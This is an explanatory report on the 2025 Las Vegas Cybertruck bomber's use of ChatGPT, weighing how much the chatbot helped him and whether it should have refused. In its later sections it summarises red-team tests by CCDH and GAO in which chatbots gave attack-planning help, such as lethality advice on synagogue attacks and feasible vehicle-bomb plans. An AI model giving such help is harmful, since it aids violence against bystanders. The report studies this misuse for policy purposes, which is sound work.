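# The Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber's use of ChatGPT, January 2025

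## The explosion and what police found in the ChatGPT records

On the morning of January 1, 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck carrying fireworks and fuel exploded at the entrance of the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, was a 37-year-old master sergeant in the US Army's Green Berets. He shot himself in the head just before the explosion. The blast injured several bystanders, but no one else died. Six days later, the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help plan the explosion. The sheriff said he knew of no earlier case on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

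The case is relevant to three disputes about chatbots: how much they add to what an attacker could do without them, which questions they should decline to answer, and whether the companies that run them should watch for dangerous users and report them to the police. All three depend on what Livelsberger asked and how ChatGPT answered, but the public has seen only part of that exchange.

### From Denver to the hotel

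Livelsberger made his preparations while on leave from his posting in Germany. Most of the dates come from a note he kept on his phone. KTNV's *Investigators* (2025), a Las Vegas television station's account of the January 7 police press conference, lists the main entries. On December 27 he bought two guns. On December 28 he picked up the Cybertruck and bought exploding targets, which are sold for shooting practice. On December 29 he bought camping gear and fuel. He rented the truck through Turo, an app that lets owners rent out their cars. He collected it in Denver, two days earlier than he had first arranged, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents. He then drove to Las Vegas, stopping in Colorado, New Mexico and Arizona.

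The note seems to have been both a log of purchases from December 21 to 31 and a record of supposed surveillance, though accounts differ on which it was. CBS News reported in *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* that Livelsberger had titled it "surveillance" or "surveil", and that police thought of it as more of a journal of activities. It covered the guns and the rental, and also showed that he believed people were following him. The title may also have referred to his own surveillance, because in the December 31 entry he planned to surveil the place he then meant to attack.

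That place was the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon. On December 31 he wrote that he was committing to it. By about 7:30 the next morning he was in Las Vegas. Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren, who presented much of the evidence, said investigators did not know why he had changed his mind or picked the Trump hotel.

Video shows him stopping to pour fuel into the back of the truck, then fuel dripping onto the ground all the way to the hotel's valet area. He pulled in under the covered entrance at about 8:40 a.m., and the truck exploded within seconds. Authorities said the next day that he had shot himself just before the detonation (Fortune, 2025), and the coroner reached the same finding in a report released in June. Police recovered no video from inside the cab. Koren, citing Tesla, said in January that the cabin camera records only in self-driving mode and does not save the footage. But according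 to The Black Vault's summary of the department's later review, someone had switched the internal cameras off by hand.

The explosion caused almost no damage to the hotel, according to the Associated Press' *Generative AI used to help plan Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* (2025). 2 News reported that most of the damage was to the interior of the truck. The injuries were minor, and all of the injured had left the hospital by January 7.

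Sources disagree on how many people were hurt. Reports from the day of the explosion onward, including O'Neil and Snow's *Firework mortars, fuel canisters found inside the Tesla Cybertruck* (2025), give seven. Fox News and The Black Vault give six in their summaries of the review that police published in November 2025. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025) covers the same review and gives seven. None of them explains the difference. Seven is better supported because officials gave that number while they were still tracking the injured.

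Police classed the truck as a vehicle-borne improvised explosive device, or car bomb. Kenny Cooper, an official of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), said on January 7 that the result could have been much greater. The more powerful part of the load had not gone off as it might have. Cooper would not guess whether Livelsberger had tried to set it off and failed or had decided against it and settled for suicide. CNN's Emma Tucker quoted his answer in *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI*: "those are just hypotheticals we can't get inside his head to answer."

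Cooper also pointed to material in the truck that could have acted as shrapnel. He took it as a sign of "an attempt to weaponize the device", which is hard to reconcile with Livelsberger's written statement that he meant to kill only himself. Cooper listed several possible causes of the fire and said investigators could neither confirm nor rule out any of them.

Livelsberger had served in the Army since 2006, deployed twice to Afghanistan, and held several Bronze Stars, one of them for valor. His Special Forces training would have included explosives. He had no criminal history, and neither the FBI nor the Las Vegas police had known of him. He had received counseling through an Army program in the previous year, and the FBI concluded that he probably had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), along with family trouble and personal grievances. A former girlfriend who had been an Army nurse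 described symptoms she associated with traumatic brain injury. In letters on his phone, he called the explosion a "wake up call" for a country he thought near collapse, denied that it was terrorism, and wrote that he needed to "cleanse" his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. He expressed support for Donald Trump, whose name was on the hotel, and for Elon Musk, whose company built the truck.

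### The questions he asked

Sheriff Kevin McMahill told reporters on January 7 that police had "clear evidence" of Livelsberger's use of ChatGPT, and Koren then showed some of the questions on screen. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* puts the number of questions at 17 or more, all typed within about an hour. The questions were in plain English, without the trick phrasing people use to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

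The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police* (2025) dates the questions to December 27, the day before he picked up the truck. Other accounts put them six days before the January 1 explosion. December 27 is five days before the explosion, or six counting both dates, so the accounts may well refer to the same day.

The questions that police showed or described fall into four groups:

- **Explosives and how they are set off.** He asked how much he would need, how fireworks compare with other explosives, and whether one particular way of setting off the material would work. Koren called the last of these an "important component" of his inquiries, in remarks quoted in ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025).
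- **Where to buy things along the route.** He asked about sellers of fireworks, and about gun shops in Denver.
- **What was legal.** One question concerned fireworks in Arizona, another the limit on buying exploding targets in Colorado.
- **How to get a phone without giving his identity.**

KTNV reported that the last question was about buying a firearm anonymously. CNN and CBS both reported that it was about buying a phone, which is more likely right. Authorities also said he had bought both guns legally.

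In early coverage, the Associated Press and other outlets reported that Livelsberger had been looking for information on "explosive targets". The phrase refers to the exploding rifle-practice targets he bought the day after he asked ChatGPT about them, not to places to bomb. None of the questions that reporters quoted or paraphrased mentions the hotel, the Grand Canyon walkway or any other place as something to attack. According to his journal, he committed to the Grand Canyon only on December 31, four days after the questions, and then went somewhere else.

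Livelsberger did not state in any of the reported questions that he wanted to hurt someone or blow something up. Koren said Livelsberger was trying to work out the amount needed for "the explosion he was looking to cause", but Koren was a police officer describing the purpose after the explosion. The wording of the questions that reporters copied down did not reveal that purpose. Police did not release the full chat logs, the stored record of a user's questions to a chatbot and its replies, so a more explicit question could be among the ones they held back.

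### What police left out

Less is known about ChatGPT's replies. Tucker noted that authorities did not say what answers Livelsberger got. The only public description comes from OpenAI, whose spokesperson said the replies contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity. No one outside the company and the investigation can check this description against the logs.

Tom's Hardware appears to have mistaken Koren's description of what Livelsberger asked ChatGPT for a description of its answer. It went much further than other outlets, reporting that Koren confirmed ChatGPT had been "instrumental" in making the plan work because one of its answers gave Livelsberger a crucial fact about setting off the explosives. This would be the most important finding of the investigation if it were right. But the remarks by Koren that ABC quoted concern what Livelsberger was "determining",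 meaning what he was trying to find out. They do not cover what ChatGPT told him, whether the answer was correct, or whether he relied on it. KTNV and the Review-Journal both covered the press conference at length, and neither reported any such confirmation.

The physical evidence does not support the stronger claim either. At the same press conference, Cooper said the ATF did not know what had ignited the load. Until investigators know, they cannot show that an answer from ChatGPT about ignition contributed to the explosion. Most of the explosive that such an answer would have been about also appears not to have detonated.

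Police could link his questions to his purchases. He asked about exploding targets on December 27, and his financial records and journal confirm that he bought some on December 28, though they were not the well-known brand he believed he was buying. The questions were therefore part of a plan he was carrying out that week. This does not show that ChatGPT gave him the idea, since he asked about the legal limit on the product and so already knew it existed. He bought the guns on the same day that he asked where to buy guns, but the published accounts give no times, so he may have asked before or after buying them.

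The slides would not have shown any ChatGPT use on another device or another day, so there may have been more to find. On January 7, investigators still had to get into a laptop and a second phone and examine a smartwatch.

### The sheriff's claims

McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer". In a more widely reported remark, quoted in MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025), he said this was the first incident he knew of "on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT helped "an individual build a particular device".

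McMahill carefully limited his statement to his own knowledge, one country and one product. Later accounts have tended to drop these limits. In September 2026, Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site, wrote that police had called the bombing the earliest case they knew of in which someone turned to ChatGPT "to build an explosive device". This version omits the country and shortens "help an individual build" to "build".

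"Game-changer" is harder to assess because McMahill did not explain in the quoted remarks what had changed. He had evidence that a bomber had consulted a chatbot. This was new to him, he thought it "instructive" for other police forces, and his department was sharing the information with them. He did not offer evidence that the bomb would have been different without the chatbot. When reporters asked whether any agency could have flagged the bomber's questions at the time, McMahill said he did not believe such a capability existed.

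### The after-action report and the classified manifesto

On November 3, 2025, the police department published a 78-page after-action report on the explosion and the response to it. An internal oversight office wrote the report, which is mostly about policing. Its nine recommendations cover matters such as communication between dispatchers, crowded command posts, protective equipment for crime scene analysts and the hazards of burning electric-vehicle batteries. Investigators had used 62 search warrants to retrace Livelsberger's route from phone data, bank records and charging-station video. They concluded that he had acted alone and that the attack was premeditated and could have caused mass casualties, but they did not call it terrorism.

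The report seems to have added very little about AI. The Review-Journal's article on it mentions AI only in a single clause, which says that Livelsberger used generative AI to help plan the attack. The Black Vault adds that the department's forensics lab extracted his "chat history", internet searches, encrypted notes and manifesto from one of two iPhones. "Chat history" could mean the ChatGPT logs or ordinary messages. The internet searches suggest that ChatGPT was not his only source of information, but none of the press accounts describes what he searched for.

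Livelsberger set out his grievances and changing plans in the six-page manifesto. It is separate from the two letters that police had already released and from his email to a retired Army intelligence officer, which a podcast made public on January 3. McMahill described parts of the manifesto on January 7 but withheld the rest, saying that some of it might be classified. He had been planning to discuss it at another news conference, but on January 9 the Defense Department declared it classified. That ended the local investigation and passed the case to federal authorities, who directed the police to stop making disclosures.

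The Review-Journal asked for a copy of the manifesto anyway. Its column *What are they hiding?* (2025) recounts how the department first argued that the document was evidence and so not a public record, then said the department "no longer has legal possession of the document". The newspaper's lawyer disputed the grounds for refusing, citing a Nevada Supreme Court ruling that one government body cannot withhold a record merely because another wants it withheld. The Defense Department closed the newspaper's federal request and sent it to the FBI, which acknowledged it but gave no date for a decision.

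None of these accounts suggests that the Defense Department also classified the chat logs. But its order came two days after the press conference, while police were still trying to get into the laptop and the second phone. The order took the case away from the police department that had made Livelsberger's questions public.

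## Whether ChatGPT gave him meaningful help

Livelsberger certainly used ChatGPT, but it is harder to say whether it helped him, because that depends on what would have happened that week if he hadn't had it. People who study the misuse of AI use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with what they could do using everything else available to them.

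### Uplift as a difference

Uplift can be written as a subtraction. Take the chance that someone succeeds with the chatbot and all their other sources, including search engines, books, friends and their own training. Then take away the chance that they succeed with the other sources alone:

uplift = P(success with the chatbot and all other sources) − P(success with the other sources alone)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trained soldier trying to make a crude device would succeed 88% of the time without a chatbot and 90% with one, an uplift of 2 percentage points. Suppose an untrained person would succeed 10% of the time without the chatbot and 30% with it, an uplift of 20 points. The untrained person gains ten times as much from the chatbot, even though the soldier is still three times as likely to succeed.

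The same invented numbers can help interpret a single attack. If the chatbot never causes someone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then 88 of the 90 trained attackers who succeed while using it would have succeeded anyway, and it made the difference for about 2% of them. Of the 30 untrained attackers who succeed while using it, it made the difference for 20, or two-thirds. So one can learn little about uplift from chat logs on a bomber's phone without knowing whether the bomber was trained.

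Whether ChatGPT's help was meaningful also depends a good deal on what counts as success, since causing some kind of explosion is much easier than killing a crowd. Time matters too. Livelsberger was on leave and blew up the truck within a week of asking his questions, so an answer that saved him a day might have mattered even if he would eventually have found it himself.

Police evidence establishes that Livelsberger used ChatGPT. It may have improved his chance of success at least slightly, but this is unproven. Nothing published supports the stronger claim that he would have had almost no chance of succeeding without it. Sheriff McMahill conflated use with help when he said that ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. Tom's Hardware came closest to saying that Livelsberger needed ChatGPT when it claimed that some of the answers were crucial to planning the explosion, but that claim appears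 to rest on a misreading of what police said.

### The argument that it added little

The case for a small uplift has four premises:

1. The information ChatGPT gave him was public.
2. He could have found it about as easily elsewhere.
3. He already had military training.
4. The device was crude, so it cannot have owed much to good advice.

OpenAI said the information was public, and at least one outside expert agreed. Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor who studies how societies adopt new technology, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal (*Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?*, 2025) that "there's nothing there that he couldn't have found elsewhere". Maynard would have worried if the chatbot had produced hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. He was presumably judging from the questions, because police had not released the replies. The questions do suggest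 Maynard was right, since they covered state fireworks law and the location of gun shops, which are public information.

Public information can still be slow to find and combine, so the first premise gives the conclusion little support without the second. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, told the Review-Journal that people could have asked the same question about the public library decades ago, but that a chatbot is faster and easier to use than a search engine, whose users must sort through results and read documents to find what they need. The newspaper also asked ChatGPT what it described as the same 22 questions. It got direct answers to all but one, and the exercise took less than eight minutes.

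The newspaper did not report how long the same 22 questions would take with a search engine, so its measurement does not show how much time ChatGPT saved. Some would probably take a minute each. Comparing the strength of different materials would take longer, because the reader would have to find several sources, judge which to trust and combine them. Even so, using ChatGPT for a list like his seems unlikely to save much more than an evening. The faster method also carries a risk, because a chatbot can combine public facts wrongly.

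His training is the best reason to think the uplift was small. As a Green Beret with some 18 years in the Army, he was much closer to the soldier in the invented example than to the untrained person. Yet some of his questions were about amounts of explosives and ways of setting them off, the subjects his training should have covered best. He may have been checking what he half remembered. Or he may have had a real gap, because someone can know military explosives without knowing how a product sold to target shooters behaves, let alone how much of it Colorado lets one customer buy. His training makes it very unlikely that ChatGPT taught him how to build a bomb, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT did not help with the details.

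The crudeness of the device is the weakest premise because it does not show that he had no help. A general-purpose chatbot would presumably be most useful for building crude devices. Fortune reported that the blast shot straight up and left the walls of the truck bed intact, which sounds like amateur work, but he may have wanted a weak blast, since he may never have tried to set off the more powerful part of the load. Police concluded in their after-action report that the attack could have caused mass casualties.

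Most of the more powerful material appears not to have detonated. So even if ChatGPT told him how to set it off, the answer added little or nothing to the explosion, whether he ignored it, decided against using it, or followed it and it failed. The answer could still have increased the risk of a larger explosion.

The other experts in the Review-Journal's article disagreed about how worried to be, mostly for reasons other than uplift. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought a model should "just shut down" requests for such content. Pierson added that a model giving out dangerous information against its maker's wishes is itself a problem, because it means the controls are not good enough. This can be true even if the uplift was zero. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist, was unsurprised by the case and concerned about accountability, because the accomplices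 to such a crime are either not human or are people whom the computer system shelters from liability. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called ChatGPT "a tool" and thought the concern was overblown and distracted from the more important question of why Livelsberger did what he did.

### Whether any answer changed what he did

Without ChatGPT's replies, the dates are the best available, though imperfect, evidence of whether it helped him. He asked his questions on December 27, so if ChatGPT changed his plan, there should be some sign of a change after that day.

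There is little evidence that ChatGPT gave him meaningful help. The log of purchases on his phone begins on December 21, so he seems to have been preparing for most of a week before he asked ChatGPT his questions. He already knew of the exploding targets he asked about, and he may have bought his guns before asking where to buy them. He later made one big change to his plan, moving it from the Grand Canyon to the Trump hotel, but none of the reported questions were about the location.

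The order of events is what one would expect if he was filling in the details of a plan he already had. ChatGPT's answers might still have had smaller effects, such as changing how much he bought or which shop he chose, or leading him to go ahead with a purchase he had doubts about. Investigators could check by comparing each reply with the receipts. If he had bought exactly the amount that ChatGPT gave as the legal limit, that would suggest he had relied on the answer, though he might have found the same limit with a search engine. Police did not present any such comparison in their reported remarks.

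Based on the public evidence, ChatGPT probably saved him some time and effort, and he would probably have carried out much the same attack without it. The full chat logs could change this conclusion.

### Skill and detection

To succeed, a bomber has to make a device that works and avoid getting caught before the attack. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, separates two ways future AI could raise the risk. AI could give plotters better technical help than they could otherwise get, or it could make them harder to detect. They could be harder to detect because AI gives them better advice on avoiding the police, or because they can consult AI and no longer need to contact other people.

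The report's review of past cases found that law enforcement foils a large fraction of bomb plots, so detection matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that police stop 50 of every 100 plots and half of the remaining devices work, which makes 25 successful attacks. If AI helped plotters hide, so that police stopped only 40, there would be 30 successful attacks, a rise of a fifth, even though no plotter had become better at making bombs. A safety test that measures only whether a chatbot gives out technical knowledge would miss this increase.

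Livelsberger's questions about explosives concerned technical skill. His question about getting a phone without giving his identity concerned avoiding detection, and his questions about legal limits may have too, since a buyer who stays within the law attracts less attention. Using a chatbot also spared him from asking a fellow soldier or a shop assistant, who might have wondered why he wanted to know.

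Using ChatGPT probably did not keep him from being caught. He was unknown to the police before he asked it anything, and his purchases left a trail of records. There is no sign that he would otherwise have needed an accomplice, and a search engine would also have let him avoid asking other people for information. Using AI to avoid such contact seems more important for a plotter who lacks skill and would otherwise have to look for a mentor. *AI and Bomb Plots* notes that some plotters now get such mentoring from other terrorists online, and that AI systems are acquiring some of the same abilities, including troubleshooting and tailored guidance.

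### Other bombers who consulted chatbots

The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025 is a useful comparison because the bomber did have help from another person. According to the Department of Justice, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, detonated a car bomb that killed him, injured numerous people and destroyed the clinic's building. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying explosive materials to Bartkus.

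According to an affidavit that the Department of Justice summarised, Bartkus asked an AI chatbot about producing powerful blasts three days before Park came to stay with him in January 2025. The two men spent part of the visit in a garage "running experiments". iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* adds that the AI discussion centred on how to create the most powerful blast, and that Park had been buying the main chemical online since October 2022. These are allegations from a criminal complaint.

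On their face, the court papers on Bartkus leave more room for meaningful help from a chatbot than the Las Vegas evidence does. Bartkus asked how strong the explosion would be about four months before the attack, and the bomb he eventually detonated destroyed a building. But he also had a supplier who had been buying the chemical for more than two years before the chat, and a garage where he could learn by trial and error. The chatbot, the supplier or the experiments could each account for the result. His experiments might have corrected a wrong answer from the chatbot, or led him to the right one without it. The court papers establish that he used the chatbot when an answer could have mattered.

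NBC News' *Helped by AI, man built bombs he planned to detonate in Manhattan* (2025) reported that federal prosecutors had indicted Michael Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island, New York, for allegedly building seven bombs with the help of AI. According to court documents, he called the process "easier than buying gun powder". This comes closer to addressing what difference AI made, because Gann was comparing it with another route. But it is only an accused man's remark, and it compares AI with buying a material rather than with looking things up.

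A British trial involved a different kind of help, encouragement. Talker News reported in September 2026 that Ben Banham, a supermarket manager from Essex, had pleaded guilty to possessing an explosive device but denied intending to cause injury or damage. Prosecutors showed jurors messages in which ChatGPT praised his preparations for a disaster and told him, "You are not paranoid." None of the quoted replies explains how to make a device. Encouragement could still make someone more likely to attempt an attack. A figure that covers only people already set on attacking omits that effect. Livelsberger's reported questions were brief and factual, and nothing made public suggests that he looked to ChatGPT for approval.

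### What grading replies can measure

A single case cannot show how much chatbots help attackers in general, but tests of many models can provide broader evidence. For its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist uses. In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), it announced that it judged around a third of the responses to give usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Since 57% of the responses were full refusals, roughly three in four of the rest must have been judged to give such help.

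Tech Against Terrorism calls this a conservative minimum. The testers asked each question once, in English, without following up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list. Real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms, and Livelsberger asked about both.

The result weakens the claim that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find. But the grades apply only to text, so they cannot show whether a real attacker would understand a reply, trust it, get the materials or keep their nerve, or whether someone determined enough would have found the same information by searching for longer. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators got four leading chatbots to help plan a bombing,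 but that test has the same limits. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to give some people a chatbot and the internet, and others the internet alone, then compare how well each group did at a harmless task requiring similar skills.

The benchmark can't establish what happened in Las Vegas either, because its testers were grading models in 2026 and Livelsberger used the ChatGPT of December 2024. Tech Against Terrorism also counts public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism or mass violence. It has counted more than 30, linked to more than 70 deaths. The count includes attackers who used AI, but it doesn't measure how many of those deaths AI contributed to.

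### Do AI companies underrate the help lone attackers get?

Terrorism analysts disagree about how much this matters. Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that AI companies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglect guns and ordinary explosives, which terrorists use far more often. Brobst counts the Las Vegas bombing among the early warnings. Brobst also responds to the argument that the information was already public, saying that making information easier to get raises the chance that someone will use it, even if it was always available.

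Others expect a smaller effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's study of how the Islamic State adopts technology, similarly finds that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones such as operational planning.

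The two sides largely agree on why attacks fail. Brobst blames technical incompetence and poor logistics, and CSIS lists stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft and logistical incompetence. They disagree about whether better information can fix these problems. Brobst thinks it often can. Broekaert and Clarke draw on earlier research that separates what a manual can teach from what people learn only by doing. Their example is the Islamic State's car bombs, which got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had been killed.

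CSIS's view is closer to Broekaert and Clarke's than the headlines suggest. CSIS accepts that small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a threat, and Broekaert and Clarke write that small efficiencies can compound into large effects. An uplift of a few percentage points may be almost impossible to notice in any one case but still lead to more deaths if enough people attempt attacks.

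Brobst's main historical evidence fits the opposing theory at least as well. Breaking Defense contrasts the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, with the much less deadly Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and attributes the difference to better access to information. But both sets of bombers had written instructions, and by Brobst's own account, the Oklahoma City bombers had also learned from their military training. Livelsberger also had military training, so he is a poor example of the unskilled attacker whom a chatbot might help most.

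## Whether ChatGPT should have refused to answer

ChatGPT may have been wrong to answer even if it made little difference to the attack. But a refusal has to be based on what the user has typed so far, which in this case, five days before the attack, was a list of short factual questions. None of the questions that reporters copied down mentioned hurting anyone.

### OpenAI's statement

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded on January 7, 2025, in a statement quoted in The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025). She said that OpenAI's models are "designed to refuse harmful instructions and minimize harmful content", and that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger "information already publicly available on the internet" and "warnings against harmful or illegal activities". She added that the company was "working with law enforcement to support their investigation".

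Bourgeois's claim about design describes an aim. Bourgeois did not say that ChatGPT had refused any of Livelsberger's requests, and the rest of the statement implies that it mostly answered them. Two outside groups later tested how often ChatGPT refuses harmful requests, but they tested newer versions than the one he used.

The Verge tried Livelsberger's questions again that January and found that ChatGPT still answered them, and that most ways of searching would have turned up the information. This test and a similar one by the Las Vegas Review-Journal support OpenAI's claim that information on these subjects was public. But neither test shows exactly what Livelsberger read, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

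Only the chat logs could confirm that ChatGPT gave warnings, and they would matter less than they sound. A warning helps someone who does not know that something is dangerous or illegal, and Livelsberger was planning to kill himself. The warnings could even count against OpenAI. If ChatGPT added one because a question looked risky, it is fair to ask why it still answered. The warning may instead have been boilerplate that it added to anything about fireworks. The logs would show which was the case, and whether ChatGPT left anything out of its answers.

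The police could confirm that OpenAI was helping them, but that has no bearing on whether ChatGPT should have answered.

### Lawful questions in a suspicious order

Most of Livelsberger's reported questions were dual-use, meaning that the answers have ordinary lawful uses but could also help someone carry out an attack. For example, nearly everyone who asks whether fireworks are legal in a given state wants to set some off without breaking the law. A chatbot that refused to answer would make it harder for them to follow the law.

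If the same person then asks where to buy fireworks along a certain highway, where the nearest gun shop is, how fireworks compare with other explosives, and how to get a phone without giving a name, each question has an innocent explanation. Together, they could come from someone who values phone privacy and is planning a holiday weekend in the desert with friends who shoot, or from someone planning an attack.

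A series of questions like this can reveal a lot about a user's intent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a million people who ask about fireworks law is planning an attack, and that each of the four later questions is ten times as common among attackers as among other users. If the questions were independent of one another, the four together would raise the chance that this user is an attacker about 10,000-fold, from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

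Even after that enormous increase in suspicion, a chatbot that refused at this point would turn away about a hundred innocent people for every attacker. The real proportion of attackers would probably be even lower, because multiplying the four figures treats the questions as independent. People who like fireworks are presumably also more likely than average to visit gun shops, so the multiplication counts some of the same evidence twice.

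Refusing because of the series of questions would also require ChatGPT to have access to the earlier ones. Livelsberger typed his questions within about an hour, but the press accounts do not make clear whether he used one conversation or several. If he opened a new one each time, ChatGPT may have had little more than the latest question to go on.

Some of his questions were less innocent than others. Shops sell exploding targets, so a lawful buyer might well ask how they work. A target shooter has much less reason to ask how much explosive he would need or how one kind compares with another. Those two questions were the strongest candidates for a guarded answer.

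### What a refusal costs

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* quotes its statement that requests such as advice for carrying out a violent act present "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm". The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also includes a red line against ever using the models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. The red line is clear about what to prevent, but it is less help in deciding whether a question about gun shops in Denver falls under it.

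Refusing too often harms many people slightly. They lose an answer they had every right to, sometimes one that would have kept them safe or within the law, and some will switch to a chatbot with fewer restrictions. In nearly every case, answering too freely does almost no harm, but in a few it does a great deal, usually to someone other than the person who asked. A company could reasonably accept many needless refusals to prevent one bombing.

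Turning away legitimate users is only worthwhile if the refusal would also hinder an attacker. If a search engine answers the question just as easily, a refusal delays the hobbyist as much as the bomber, and there are far more hobbyists. So OpenAI's point about public information is a decent argument for answering questions about state fireworks law, but a weaker one for answering questions where the chatbot would save the user real work.

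### From flat refusals to partial answers

In 2025 OpenAI moved from choosing between a full answer and a flat refusal to what it calls "safe completions". In a May 2026 post, it described this approach as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously to the rest where that is safe.

This makes the chatbot's answer depend less on a guess about who is asking. A chatbot that can only answer or refuse gives either full information or none, depending on how suspicious the question looks. With a safe completion, it can give both the hobbyist and the bomber an answer that would be acceptable for either to have. If asked how fireworks compare with other explosives, it could explain in general terms why some are more dangerous and leave out anything that would help someone build a device. The hobbyist would get less detail, though he probably would not need what was left out.

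With this approach, a patient user might still assemble several harmless partial answers into something more useful, and someone still has to decide how much detail is too much. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 post *Our commitment to community safety* that the line between benign and harmful uses "can be subtle". It said it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could "meaningfully enable violence", but to allow neutral questions about violence while leaving out operational detail.

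In the same post, OpenAI wrote that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse, and that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise such signs. That ability would have mattered most in December 2024. OpenAI did not publish figures in the post on how well it works or how often it wrongly flags a harmless user.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced tighter rules. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also limit weapons information for teenagers, even when a question appears harmless. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over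 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will be more cautious with any user whose recent chats show warning signs of violence.

The limits on past attacks apply even to information available elsewhere online. In January 2025 OpenAI defended ChatGPT's answers partly on the grounds that the information was publicly available. By October 2026 it no longer treated this as a sufficient reason to answer, at least on this subject.

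The new rules probably would not have stopped Livelsberger. He was 37 and none of his reported questions was about an earlier attack, so only the rule about warning signs could have applied to him. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI did not define what counts as a warning sign.

### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old with a plan

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test how chatbots respond to users who make their intentions plain. According to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), the tests ran from November 5 to December 11, 2025 and used the default free versions of ten chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. According to CCDH's summary of its report *Killer Apps*, they presented themselves as planning a violent attack before asking about places to target and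 weapons to use.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that across 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. ChatGPT assisted in 61% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, puts the total at 720 responses. If the testers divided these evenly among the chatbots, ChatGPT gave 72 responses and assisted in about 44 of them.

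OpenAI called the testers' methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to refuse more reliably. The Irish Examiner does not report what OpenAI thought the flaws were. Google said the testers had used an older model, and Meta said it had fixed the problem.

One reasonable objection is that "actionable assistance" covers very different things. ChatGPT advised a user asking about attacks on synagogues on what would be most lethal, and it gave a user interested in school violence a campus map, which anyone can find. But this objection has limited force because the user had already explained why he wanted the map, and a librarian who heard the same explanation would not give him one.

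Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, so the technology of late 2025 clearly allowed chatbots to refuse in these conditions. CCDH concluded that most companies were choosing not to use the available guardrails.

However, the published results cover only users planning violence, so a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score. My AI told one tester that it could not provide information about buying guns, which was the right answer for a 13-year-old with a violent plan. If it gives the same answer to an adult looking for a hunting rifle, it is following a blanket rule rather than recognising a threat. To find out, the testers would have had to ask each chatbot the same closing questions without the violent introduction.

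### The government's test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, used adult testers, who were more persistent. Meyer reported that they posed as ordinary users. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, describes tests from that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO assigned each chatbot at random to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

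All four chatbots produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. Two plans described a bomb in a vehicle, the same broad type of attack as in Las Vegas. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had combined it into workable plans within hours, which would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

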